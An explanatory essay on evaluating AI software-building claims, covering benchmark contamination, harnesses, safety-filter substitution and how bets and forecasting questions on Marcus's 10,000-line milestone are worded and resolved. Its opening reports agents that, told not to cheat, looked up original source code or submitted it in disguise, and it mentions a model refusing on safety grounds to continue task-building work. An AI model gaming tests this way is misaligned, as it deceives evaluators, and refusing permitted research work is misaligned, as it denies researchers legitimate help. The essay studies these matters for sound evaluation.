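An agent with internet access may be able to find the source code of the program it is supposed to write. To measure how often this happens, John Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access on ProgramBench and told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then checked the record of each attempt for signs that the agent had looked up the source code or submitted the original program in disguise. A task counted as flagged if most judges saw a violation.

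The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly for looking up source code. They flagged only 1% for GPT-5 mini, perhaps because it does little on each task. In the main experiment, it averaged 15 calls per task, compared with 475 for Sonnet 4.6.

These rates could be too high or too low, because the judges were split on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models. An evaluator who allows internet access and tries to catch cheating afterwards will probably miss some cheating and wrongly accuse some agents, which is why ProgramBench's official runs have no internet access.

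Zero2Repo has narrower restrictions. Pei Yang and colleagues block websites that host code, block attempts to install the original package, and scan the finished program for uses of that package. An agent that fails the scan gets one chance to correct its work.

Looking things up is a normal part of programming, and an agent that found good free booking software and installed it for the clinic would be doing its job well. But the result wouldn't be evidence that AI can write a booking system.

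### Remembering the answer

Blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model has memorised in training. One precaution is to make the agent use a different programming language from the original program, so that it can't simply reproduce remembered code. John Yang and colleagues tried this on ProgramBench. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores hardly changed.

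The drop for Opus could mean that memory had been helping it, or that the original program's language suited the task better. The GPT models' improvement can't be due to memory and suggests that they had been choosing their languages badly. Changing the language affects too many things at once to measure how much a model remembers. A model could also remember how a program works and write the same method in another language.

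Evaluators can also disguise the original project. Pei Yang and colleagues replaced project and author names with neutral ones, but they warn that a model may still recognise a project and recall its code.

Using recently published projects is a stronger precaution, because a model can't have memorized code that appeared after its training data was collected. Zero2Repo's results give a rough idea of how much familiarity matters. Across all 18 combinations of model and harness, agents solved 100 of 198 attempts at the 11 tasks from well-known projects (51%) and 34 of 108 attempts at the other six (31%). The other six may be harder, and one of them was never solved. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, did almost as well on them, solving five of the six compared with ten of the 11 from well-known projects.

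Later models will train on projects that are new today, so Pei Yang and colleagues plan to draw each version of the benchmark from the latest projects and, where possible, from private code. SRE-Bench already uses private programs, though it tests whether AI can understand a compiled program rather than build one. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Popular AI (2026) in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the SRE-Bench challenges on one attempt and 99.2% within four. Memory of public source code is unlikely to explain scores like these, so it probably isn't the main reason AI has become good at decompiling games either.

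### Model, harness and date

The harness is a form of help that published results often leave out. On Zero2Repo, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in Codex but 12 in OpenCode, and GPT-6 Sol solved 9 in Codex but 6 in OpenCode. A company's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 tasks in OpenCode but 11 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Each task was run only once, so part of this difference must be chance. GPT-6 Astra solved four tasks only in Codex and one only in OpenCode. If the harness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 38% of the time. Pei Yang and colleagues accept that their comparison was not controlled, but conclude that identifying a result requires naming the harness as well as the model.

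Heumann's team tried several harnesses for the shooter and found that the choice "barely mattered", but they had added so much to the standard harnesses that they were in effect using a tailored one. Besides the automatic check, they wrote detailed project instructions and had the agents reread them every hour. They also gave the agents a shared chat channel and made them condense their working notes earlier than usual, to keep them focused. Given only the game and a one-line request, the same models would probably have produced something closer to the team's first month of work.

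How much a project costs also affects what its result shows. Building the shooter took 600 to 700 billion tokens by Heumann's estimate. He put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions or at least $200,000 without them, according to Tom's Hardware. The same project could therefore pass or fail a cost limit, such as the one in Marcus's bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, depending on which price counts. On smaller jobs, a bigger budget does not guarantee a better result. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in Codex for $80.57, while Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode for $195.69. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved seven for $3.36.

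Sometimes a model other than the one named did some of the work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, filters checked every request for topics including cybersecurity, biology and the engineering of AI models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that in Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that the filters flagged. The answer didn't mention the switch, so evaluators had to search the logs for it. Evaluators who connected to the model directly got a refusal, unless they had turned on the same substitution.

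Because of this substitution, Fable 5's ProgramBench score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. Zero2Repo has no score for the later Fable 5.1 because the model sometimes refused on safety grounds to continue while the researchers were building the tasks.

Evaluators had to decide whether to measure what Fable 5 could do or what its users would get. Vals AI published both scores. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th. The public can't use the model without its filters, but a score that includes them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them. At one point, Anthropic withdrew the model entirely, so outsiders could no longer test it.

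A useful result therefore includes the model, harness and date, for example "GPT-6 Astra in Codex, October 2026". The date matters because a company can change its filters, harness or the model it supplies without changing the names.

### The AI alone, or a person with AI?

There are two defensible answers, and they support different claims. Some people think only what AI does alone should count, because any other test mixes the AI's ability with that of the people helping it. Others would count whatever a person can now produce with AI, since that is how people actually use it, and human programmers also rely on tools, tests and colleagues.

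| Claim | Whose ability to judge | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic without a programmer can get a working booking system | The AI's alone, apart from the manager's answers | Success with users who can't read code |
| AI can do a programmer's whole job | The AI's alone | Success on unfamiliar software with no expert repairs |
| One programmer can now do the work of a team | A person's with AI | Much less time or money than the same person would need without AI |
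| Companies that sell software face cheap copies | A person's with AI | Copies that customers use in place of the originals |

Marcus's criterion allows help only from a non-expert user, so it belongs with the claims about what AI can do alone. The rebuilt shooter is poor evidence that AI can meet it, because Heumann's team designed the process, wrote the instructions and supplied the check. But the shooter is good evidence that a few skilled people with AI can recover most of a large commercial game in three months.

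Claims about what a person can build with AI also need a comparison, because a good enough programmer can succeed with almost any tool. The 74 days for Pilotwings 64 show why AI shouldn't get the credit for everything an expert finishes quickly. The clones of Word and Photoshop show that one developer can now produce something that resembles a commercial product very quickly, but they don't yet show that customers can switch, since by the project's own estimates the clones are only about half ready for real work.

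The share of the work done by AI doesn't determine which kind of claim a project supports. Suppose an agent writes 95% of a program and an expert writes the rest. The agent could have finished alone if the expert only saved time, but if the expert wrote the part that the agent had tried and failed to write, the project is evidence that it couldn't have. Lewis's figure of 4.8% doesn't show which of these happened, although he says that no amount of AI could have replaced the people who helped him. To find out, someone would have to run the project again without the experts.

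## How do bets and forecasting questions word the milestone?

Marcus's fourth task, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, appears in two wagers and two forecasting questions. The wagers are Marcus's 2022 challenge to Elon Musk and a 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. The questions are on Manifold and on Metaculus, a site where people publish probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. All four require practically the same amount of code, but their resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a bet or question, differ in other ways.

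| | Musk challenge | Marcus–Brundage bet | Manifold market | Metaculus question (title) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Natural-language specification, or conversation with a non-expert | The same | Natural-language specification, with follow-up questions | Not mentioned |
| Size | More than 10,000 lines | More than 10,000 lines | At least 10,000 lines | More than 10,000 lines |
| Correctness | "Bug-free", reliably | "Bug-free", reliably | No more bugs than a person's version | "Bug-free", reliably |
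| Help allowed | No gluing together of existing libraries | The same, with some tailoring of the system to the task | Tests, several submissions, and libraries at the rate people use them | Not mentioned |
| Cost limit | None | About $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task | None | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | Before 2030 |
| Who decides | Nobody agreed | A panel that both sides accept | The market's author | Metaculus |

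### The challenge to Musk

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks in 2029. The other four tasks are to explain what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Others added money, raising the stake to $500,000 within days, according to Wadhwa and Marcus. Musk had not replied a week after the offer. Marcus left the ground rules for the two of them to work out, so the challenge has no judge or procedure.

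To win the bet, Musk would have needed AI to do any three of the five tasks. An AI that handled films, novels and proofs would have been enough, even if it couldn't write a simple working program. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three.

The same letter defines artificial general intelligence as flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The software task is stricter than that definition, because people don't reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug.

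The list began as an idea for forecasting questions, and Marcus and Davis wrote an earlier version for someone working with Metaculus. Two weeks after the letter to Musk, Matthew Barnett had put all five tasks on the site. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) reported that Metaculus forecasters thought Musk would probably win the bet if he accepted it.

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected to the software task. One wrote that humans can't consistently meet it, "certainly not without testing". Another suggested that "bug-free" could charitably mean free of catastrophic bugs. A third defended the strict version by comparing it to multiplying ten-digit numbers, which most people get wrong but a computer with modest arithmetic ability should get right. That argument is good for slips such as a mistyped name but weaker for bugs that come from misunderstanding the client, where a computer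 has no natural advantage.

### Ten tasks and a panel

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The software task is worded exactly as it was in 2022. Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking to avoid depending on advances in robotics. They added tasks involving legal briefs, short biographies, unfamiliar video games, Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.

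If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate their own stakes whatever happens, so the bet decides who picks the charities. At these odds, Brundage needs a chance of winning above 10/11, or about 91%, for the bet to be worth making on financial grounds. Marcus and Brundage say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and don't show what Marcus believes.

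As with Musk, the result of the bet doesn't show whether AI completed the software task. Brundage could win even if AI failed that task, because he needs only eight of the ten. He could also lose after AI had mastered software, since an AI that did everything except the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks would have only seven.

The panel decides what is "technically feasible" at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage illustrate with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. Nobody needs to have built the program by the deadline. Marcus and Brundage chose this wording so that a task wouldn't count as failed just because no company had a commercial reason to attempt it. The panel may consult anyone and take months to decide. In February 2028, it could have a model that existed in December 2027 build a booking system, and treat the result as evidence of what was feasible in December.

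For the software task, this means the panel must judge what would have happened. Unless it runs a trial, which would give it good evidence, it must extrapolate from programs that people built for other reasons, such as Claude's C compiler. The compiler is longer than 10,000 lines and cost about a fiftieth of the computing budget, but the agents that built it had existing test suites, which a non-expert with an idea for a new program wouldn't have.

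The bet's allowance of ten person-weeks also needs interpreting. Epoch AI thinks an engineer might rebuild gotree, a program of more than 10,000 lines, in as little as two weeks without AI, so a person could write the whole program within the allowance. Marcus and Brundage almost certainly didn't intend that. They mention the allowance alongside a warning against systems made for a single task, so the effort is presumably for preparing the AI. However, the software task lacks the phrase "with little or no human involvement", which appears in the book, screenplay and science tasks, so a careful panel would have to rule that nobody may spend those weeks fixing the code.

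### Twenty out of twenty for mathematics

The bet sets a numerical standard for reliability only in the proof-translation task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, Davis, who had originally framed it, helped to clarify it. The AI will get 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, whose proofs quote only results that are already in computer-checkable libraries or that need limited further reading. It must succeed on all 20, though the judges still make the final decision.

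A system needs about a 97% chance of success on each paper to have an even chance of passing all twenty. The software task includes the word "reliably" but doesn't specify a number of programs, a required success rate or a rule for choosing the programs. One commenter on Marcus's announcement called the bet "open to cherry picking", since an AI can always succeed once by luck. Another pointed out that a compiler or the core of an operating system is much harder to build than a copy of the blogging site Substack, and that 10,000 lines can do far more in some programming languages than in others.

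The number of programs the panel requires could decide the outcome. Suppose a system delivers a program with no detectable fault 90% of the time. It will probably pass if the panel asks for one program, but its chance falls to 12% if the panel adopts the mathematics rule and asks for 20 out of 20. The budget would allow the longer test. Twenty programs at gotree's $251 each would cost about $5,000, and even 20 compilers at nearly $20,000 each would cost less than $400,000.

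The panel has broad discretion to fill these gaps. In an exchange about films with ambiguous endings, the writer of a reply that appears to come from Marcus noted that the judges had this discretion and that Marcus was not one of them. The writer would have counted "hard to say", followed by the considerations on each side, as a great answer, which is a lenient standard for a sceptic. But that standard was for questions about films, and a panel could be just as lenient about "bug-free" or could take the word literally.

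### Where the bet stood in 2026

According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year, and he "wouldn't be shocked" if the number were zero.

The ten tasks came up again in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence, "I do think we're there," and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also notes that Marcus answered Huang by citing the criteria from the Brundage bet, which suggests he was still willing to be judged by them.

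Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "pretty impressive" and probably a genuine advance, but said the key question was how robust its abilities are. Marcus expected it to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The software milestone includes both kinds of task. Hidden tests can verify a rebuilt gotree, but much of the difficulty in the clinic's booking system is in deciding what the manager's page means.

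The claims about Astra also show why Marcus and Brundage don't want ten completely separate systems to perform the ten tasks. Days after those statements, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's models can do would make it look more general than it is. The bet's panel may decide how general a system has to be, so it could accept or reject one model that uses a different harness for each task.

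### The Manifold version

The creator of Manifold's market for 2029 is its only judge and explicitly overrides Marcus's opinion. The market compares the AI's program with human work, which is closer than "bug-free" to a test of human-level reliability, but someone has to find or imagine a person's version of the same program.

The author also limited how difficult the programs must be. The AI should be able to write small and medium projects that the median programmer at a company like Google or Amazon could, and they should be good enough for those companies to use. The author excludes efficient optimising compilers and highly secure code, so the poor optimisation in Claude's C compiler wouldn't count against AI in this market. An insecure banking system probably wouldn't either. But the author doesn't say how much security a "typical" website needs, and a clinic's website also holds private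 data.

The title leaves out the word "reliably", but the author mentions two kinds of evidence, a benchmark and an agent that handles typical work, and both would involve more than one program. The author decides how many programs are needed and what share must succeed.

The same author did set a number for mathematics. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* will count as a yes if an AI can translate at least 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post to a large public archive in 2029. The Brundage bet is based on the same sentence by Marcus but requires 20 out of 20. A system that translated exactly 75% of proofs would meet Manifold's threshold but would have only a 0.3% chance of translating 20 out of 20 equally difficult proofs. In practice the bet's proofs might be easier, because they can rely only on results that are already in the libraries or close to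 them. Even so, people using different versions could disagree about whether AI had met Marcus's mathematics criterion, and each could be correct under their own version.

### The Metaculus version

Metaculus asks in its question's title whether AI will "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030. The title keeps the strictest parts of Marcus's sentence but leaves out the non-expert user and the ban on gluing libraries together. Someone who reads only the title could think that AI may work from an expert's hundred-page specification, or write a program that mostly connects large ready-made parts.

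The forecast was already high when the best coding agents were much weaker than those of 2026. In October 2024, it was 88% on the page for Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, and Metaculus showed it at 90% later that month. By November 2025, it had reached 95%, as shown beside *When will a free and public AI be able to write* (LordNPython, 2023), which asks about 50,000-line programs. The question being forecast was still open at that time.

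### One program, four verdicts

Suppose that in June 2027 an agent builds the clinic a new booking system from the manager's page, with no human help except the manager's answers to questions. The program has 12,000 lines, not counting tests, and costs $60. Testers spend a week on it and find three minor faults. The printed daily list cuts off long surnames, the calendar starts the week on Sunday although the page asked for Monday, and a patient who moves an appointment sees the old time until the page reloads. A contractor working from the same page delivers a program with five similarly minor faults.

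| Version | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Musk challenge | Not met | Three faults are more than none, and there is no judge who could excuse them |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Up to the panel | The judges may ask whether the system could have removed the faults within the budget |
| Manifold market | Probably met, if other typical projects go as well | Three faults are fewer than the contractor's five |
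| Metaculus question | Not met, if the judge takes the title literally | Three faults are more than none |

The bet is the hardest to judge. A judge who favoured Brundage could argue that the project had used $60 of a million-dollar allowance. With the rest, the agent could have written the program several times, compared the versions, and paid for a hundred times as much testing, so a fault-free program was feasible even though this one had faults. A judge who favoured Marcus could reply that more money helps only if the system can find its own faults. In TestSuiteBench, tests by three different models together caught only 59% of the planted faults. The second judge would probably want to see a trial before accepting that a bigger budget would catch the other 41%, although minor faults in a calendar should be easier to find than faults planted to be subtle.

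Changing a few details changes the verdicts in different ways:

- If the contractor's version had only one minor fault, the AI would fail on Manifold, although its own program would be exactly the same.
- If the manager had noticed all three faults and the agent had repaired them, the Musk and Brundage versions would have no obvious reason to object, because both allow interaction with a non-expert user. If it took professional testers to notice them, the help would no longer come from a non-expert.
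- If the agent had built the program in June 2028, it would meet the Manifold and Metaculus deadlines but be too late for the bet, unless the panel decided that a model from 2027 could have done the same.
- If the agent had tried 20 clinics and satisfied 18, the Manifold author might well be content. A panel that borrowed the bet's rule for mathematics would not be.

The judges disagree even though they all have the same test report and agree on what the program does. More testing would help only those who are still deciding how many faults there are.

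### Why the forecasts don't transfer

An AI that reliably writes programs with no bugs also writes them with no more bugs than a person would. So if the Metaculus version comes true, the Manifold version should too, and Manifold's probability should be at least as high. But Manifold's forecast was lower. Its market was at 80% in July 2025, while Metaculus was at 90% nine months earlier and 95% four months later.

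The two sites attract different people and give them different incentives. Manifold's traders have to tie up play money for years to profit from a question about 2029. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who seems to have worked on Manifold acknowledged in 2022 that this can make long-term markets inaccurate. The Metaculus forecasters may also have been predicting something other than the literal title, since they want to be right about how the question will resolve, and a reasonable forecaster might expect a judge to forgive a few small bugs.

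Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 95% chance of matching people's bug counts by the end of 2029, but only a 30% chance of reliably writing code with no bugs. The right forecast is 95% if the judge will compare AI with people, and 30% if the judge will take "bug-free" literally. If there is a 90% chance of the first kind of judge, the right forecast is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%. The forecaster's beliefs about AI are the same in all three cases, so a reader who sees only the 88.5% can't separate the forecaster's confidence in AI from their confidence that the judge will be lenient.

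Bundling tasks together makes forecasts even harder to compare. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below the 91% that would justify the bet's odds. A forecast beside it gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's five 2022 achievements would happen before 2030, roughly the result Musk would have needed to win. Four of those five achievements are also in the Brundage bet.

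These forecasts don't contradict each other, because Brundage has two fewer years, needs eight successes instead of three, and must get at least one of them from the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. Someone could have agreed with the 17% while being certain that AI would write flawless software by 2027, or with the 96% while thinking that AI would never write reliable software, since success with films, novels and proofs is enough. Barnett's question about cooking stood at only 27% in October 2024, so forecasters were mainly counting on those three tasks and software.

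## What happens when the conditions of a forecast turn out to be unclear?

Sometimes the deadline for a bet or forecasting question arrives and the judges can't agree on whether the event happened. The five usual remedies each have a drawback.

| Remedy | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Annul the question | Nobody gets a bad score because of an unclear sentence | Good forecasts earn nothing either |
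| Amend the wording | The question survives | Earlier forecasts now apply to a question nobody had asked when people made them |
| Let the author decide | It is quick, and the author knows what the question meant | Forecasters have to guess one person's taste |
| Appoint a panel | Experts can handle cases that no rule foresaw | It takes time, and the members may disagree |
| Defer to a named benchmark or publication | Anyone can look up the answer | The source may be wrong, change or measure something else |

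### Could someone who knew everything answer?

Decision analysts try to catch unclear questions in advance with the clarity test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but won't guess what anyone meant. If the clairvoyant could answer the question without asking for an explanation, it is clear. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that would have trouble passing, because it is unclear how to define such a goal or distinguish it from goals its creators did supply.

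The question "Will an AI build the clinic a working booking system by the end of 2027?" also fails the clairvoyant test. The clairvoyant could list every appointment and every fault, including the one double booking in March, and still not know whether the system counts as working, because the question doesn't define the word. It would have a definite answer if it asked whether the system will pass all forty of the manager's tests on 31 December 2027.

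A question can pass the clarity test and still be impossible for a person to judge. For example, no judge could find out whether any program written by AI ran through the whole of 2027 without a fault, although the clairvoyant in the test would know. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the evidence about what happened is missing or contradictory. It annuls a question when the question itself is unclear despite clear facts, or when one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Forecasters get no score in either case. Until April 2023, the site called both outcomes ambiguous.

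Metaculus may also annul a question that has no realistic way to resolve as "no". Questions about what AI can do are prone to this problem. An AI that fails a hundred times to write a certain program might still succeed with a better request, so failures can't settle the question the way one success can. A deadline only partly helps, because the judge still has to decide how hard people should have tried before it passed.

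### The annulled question about 50,000 lines

On 13 June 2023, Metaculus opened LordNPython's question about when a free and public AI would be able to write working programs of at least 50,000 lines. It was due to stay open until 2050, but Metaculus annulled it on 25 June 2024. By then 38 people had made forecasts, and their median date was 28 July 2026.

Under Metaculus's definitions, an annulment means that the question was at fault, not the evidence. The question's title alone has several possible faults. "Free" could mean that the AI costs nothing or that anyone may copy and modify it. "Working" could mean anything from starting up to having no known bugs. The title also doesn't say how many "programs" are required or what success rate is needed. Checking the programs would also have been difficult, because a judge with 15 minutes would have to read about 55 lines a second to finish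 one.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful people can reasonably read them differently, one will get a poor score through no fault of their own. Annulling the question prevents that, and was also easy to justify in 2024, when the median forecast was still two years away and few people had taken part.

In February 2026, five months before the median date, Anthropic published the C compiler of about 100,000 lines that its agents had written. A judge would have had to decide whether a compiler that builds Linux but fails on "hello world" is working, and whether a model that costs nearly $20,000 to run for two weeks is free. Depending on how strictly the judge read those conditions, the forecasters were either remarkably accurate or too early. Because the question had already been annulled, they got neither credit nor blame.

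Annulments probably also make forecasters' records look more clear-cut than they should. People rarely argue about a clear success or failure, so the annulled questions are mostly close calls. Having a question annulled can be frustrating for forecasters. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten was especially disappointed that a favourite 2025 question, about an AI's Starbucks order, had been annulled.

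### A 2,000-line program and its changing rules

Amending a question keeps it usable but can be unfair to people who have already made forecasts. Metaculus therefore strongly discourages changes after a question opens. Its staff may still clarify a question, preferably while it is new, if the conditions contradict each other or if adding detail wouldn't change the meaning much. Polymarket, where people bet real money through cryptocurrency, gives itself more freedom. According to its *Market Clarifications*, the company may narrow a vague term "even if it goes against prevailing market assumptions", and it doesn't usually give detailed reasons.

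On Manifold, the person who writes a question can amend it and decides the result. Manifold's market on whether a widely available model could write a sophisticated 2,000-line program by the end of 2025 began with a long list of requirements. The program had to have several user interfaces, store different types of object in a database and do several things at once. It also had to combine the output of several leading AI models, at least one of them less than 30 days old. Logan Zoellner, who wrote the question, changed or clarified the conditions while people were trading.

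| Date | Change or clarification | Effect on the AI's chances |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2024 | The program must run and a person must be able to use its interface, but the author will be generous in close cases | Mixed |
| 28 December 2024 | The request may have 3,000 words instead of 500, and the program needs only 500 lines | Better |
| 8 April 2025 | Nobody may refine the request through long exchanges with the model | Worse |
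| 21 July 2025 | The finished program must use several AI models, but one model is expected to write the code | Little change |
| 21 July 2025 | The author will use professional judgement to reject requests that someone seems to have refined this way | Harder to predict |

The figure of 500 lines was probably a slip. A trader had objected that the author's example, a game similar to the commercial hit Genshin Impact, could never fit in 2,000 lines. After some discussion, Zoellner wrote that the limit would rise to "3000 words/500 lines". Manifold's automatic summary recorded this as a new minimum length, while the title and the list of requirements kept 2,000. Zoellner reported in 2025 that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could consistently write about 250 lines before making basic errors. The difference mattered because that was one doubling short of 500 lines but three short of 2,000.

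The April change contradicted part of the original description, which allowed people to "prompt-engineer", or word their requests carefully to get better results. The change came after a trader asked whether someone could perfect a request over many attempts and then submit only the final version. Zoellner answered that this would break both the letter and the spirit of the rules. That is a reasonable way to stop people from doing the AI's work, but it lowered the chances of winning for anyone who had bet on "yes" because they planned to refine a request. In July, another user pointed out that nobody could tell if people refined their requests in private. Zoellner replied that with so little at stake it probably wouldn't be an issue.

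The market stood at 57% in a version of the Manifold page from before the April change, and at 12% in December 2025. One commenter had called the result a "no", partly from personal experience. We can't tell from the price alone how much of the fall came from stricter rules and how much from slow progress. Even a definite "no" would be weak evidence that AI couldn't write 2,000 working lines, because a good program wouldn't qualify if it didn't use a model released in the previous month.

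Zoellner had advantages as a judge, having written code with language models every day and tried similar requests on each new model, which few panels would do. Manifold's market for 2029 uses the same arrangement, but Metaculus forbids it and has its own staff resolve every question.

### Panels, councils and votes

If the terms of a bet turn out to be unclear, the two people who made it can still agree on a judge. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal products for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "a restaurant", "selling" or "regularly". An arbiter made the terms more precise and settled the dispute. This works if both sides still trust each other, but a site with hundreds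 of forecasters can't ask all of them to approve a judge.

A resolution council is a person or group chosen in advance to answer a question by judgement. Councils are central to *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list commissioned by the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, because no official statistic can settle many of its questions. One asks what fraction of labour AI and other technology will automate between 2023 and various later years. A council would estimate how many fewer hours people would need to produce the same things as in 2023, or close substitutes. If a clinic's receptionists spent ten hours a week on bookings in 2023 and now need one, 90% of that work has been automated. *AI safety forecasting questions* acknowledges that each such answer might need a small research project. It also calls its line between questions suitable for a tournament and questions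 too hard to resolve "fairly arbitrary".

A council can also judge whether something was possible even if nobody tried it, as the panel for Marcus and Brundage's bet can. But forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion as well as the event. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares relying on a council to passing a vague law and leaving judges to interpret it. The judges can adapt to cases nobody foresaw, but until they rule, people don't know what the law allows.

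Councils take too many resources to use for every question, so Metaculus reserves them for those that might be among the most important 1% on the site. It may also replace a member who is no longer available, which is sensible for questions that run for decades.

Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. As Astral Codex Ten explains, voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners, so each tries to vote the way most others will. The obvious choice is usually the true answer, but the system can fail. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States pushed for a "yes" while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, too late to change the result. The company then switched its recommendation to "yes", apparently to keep its record of never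 being overruled, and "yes" won with 99% of the vote.

At Kalshi, a rival American site, a member of staff decides. That avoids campaigns among voters, but users have to trust the company entirely.

### What a forecast of 63% can mean

A forecast about any unclear question, such as Marcus's software task, depends partly on the judge. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will be able to build working booking systems by the deadline. If it can, there is a 70% chance that the judge will recognise this. Assuming the judge never says "yes" by mistake, the chance of a "yes" is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%.

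Another forecaster might give AI a 70% chance of succeeding and the judge a 90% chance of applying the question correctly, and would also answer 63%. If the question is reworded clearly enough that any judge would apply it correctly, the first forecast should rise to 90% and the second only to 70%.

If the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt 20% of the time, the first forecaster's chance of a "yes" rises by 0.1 × 0.2, from 63% to 65%.

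Annulment complicates the calculation because annulled questions aren't scored. Suppose that when AI succeeds, the judge says "yes" 70% of the time, annuls the question 20% of the time and says "no" 10% of the time. When AI fails, the judge always says "no". The first forecaster, who gives AI a 90% chance of success, should then expect a "yes" 63% of the time, a "no" 19% of the time and an annulment 18% of the time. Since only "yes" and "no" count, the best forecast is 63/82, or about 77%, even though the forecaster's opinion of AI hasn't changed.

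A panel's voting rule has an even bigger effect. In Metaculus' *Self resolving question methods*, a user proposed sending disputed questions to three people and resolving them as ambiguous unless all three agreed. If each judge independently had a 70% chance of recognising a success, all three would recognise it only about 34% of the time.

| Judges | Yes | No | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 63% | 37% | 0% |
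| Majority of three | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Three who must agree | 31% | 12% | 57% |

Real judges see the same wording and evidence, so their mistakes aren't independent. A majority would therefore improve on one judge by less than the table suggests, and panels would be unanimous more often. But requiring unanimity will still leave unanswered many of the hard questions that people needed a panel for.

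### When the answer comes from a named source

A forecast tied to a benchmark still needs a judge. Forecasters can replace the question of whether AI can build software with whether any model will score 50% on ProgramBench by a certain date, but somebody still has to decide which score counts, as the two very different results for Claude Fable 5.1 showed.

A score can also be correct without measuring what people care about. *AI safety forecasting questions* warns that OpenAI may not have kept a benchmark's questions and answers out of GPT-4's training data, in which case a high score would not meaningfully measure the model's intelligence.

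Publications can also be wrong when a forecast is resolved. The Astral Codex Ten article describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, which was to resolve when a major news organisation published the figure. The *New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi followed its rules exactly and kept the earlier number, which rewarded the traders who were wrong.

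In a worse case, a Polymarket question about whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, someone changed the map to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened. The market resolved as "yes", the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute called the change unapproved. A benchmark that competitors run and report themselves could face similar pressure if enough money depended on it.

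If the source used to resolve a question disappears, Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent unless the question forbids this. For a coding benchmark, the choice of replacement could decide the result, because harder tasks or stricter marking would lower scores.

### Which survey predictions came true?

Expert surveys have the same problem on a larger scale, because they ask about many milestones at once and nobody has to decide whether each one has been met. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, and they repeated the survey in 2022. Scott Alexander later graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and wrote that it was "hard and subjective" to decide when each milestone had been reached.

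One milestone was to write Python code for algorithms like quicksort, a standard method of putting a list in order. The median expert in 2016 expected it in 2026. Alexander lists it as met in 2021, but the median expert in 2022 still expected it in 2025.

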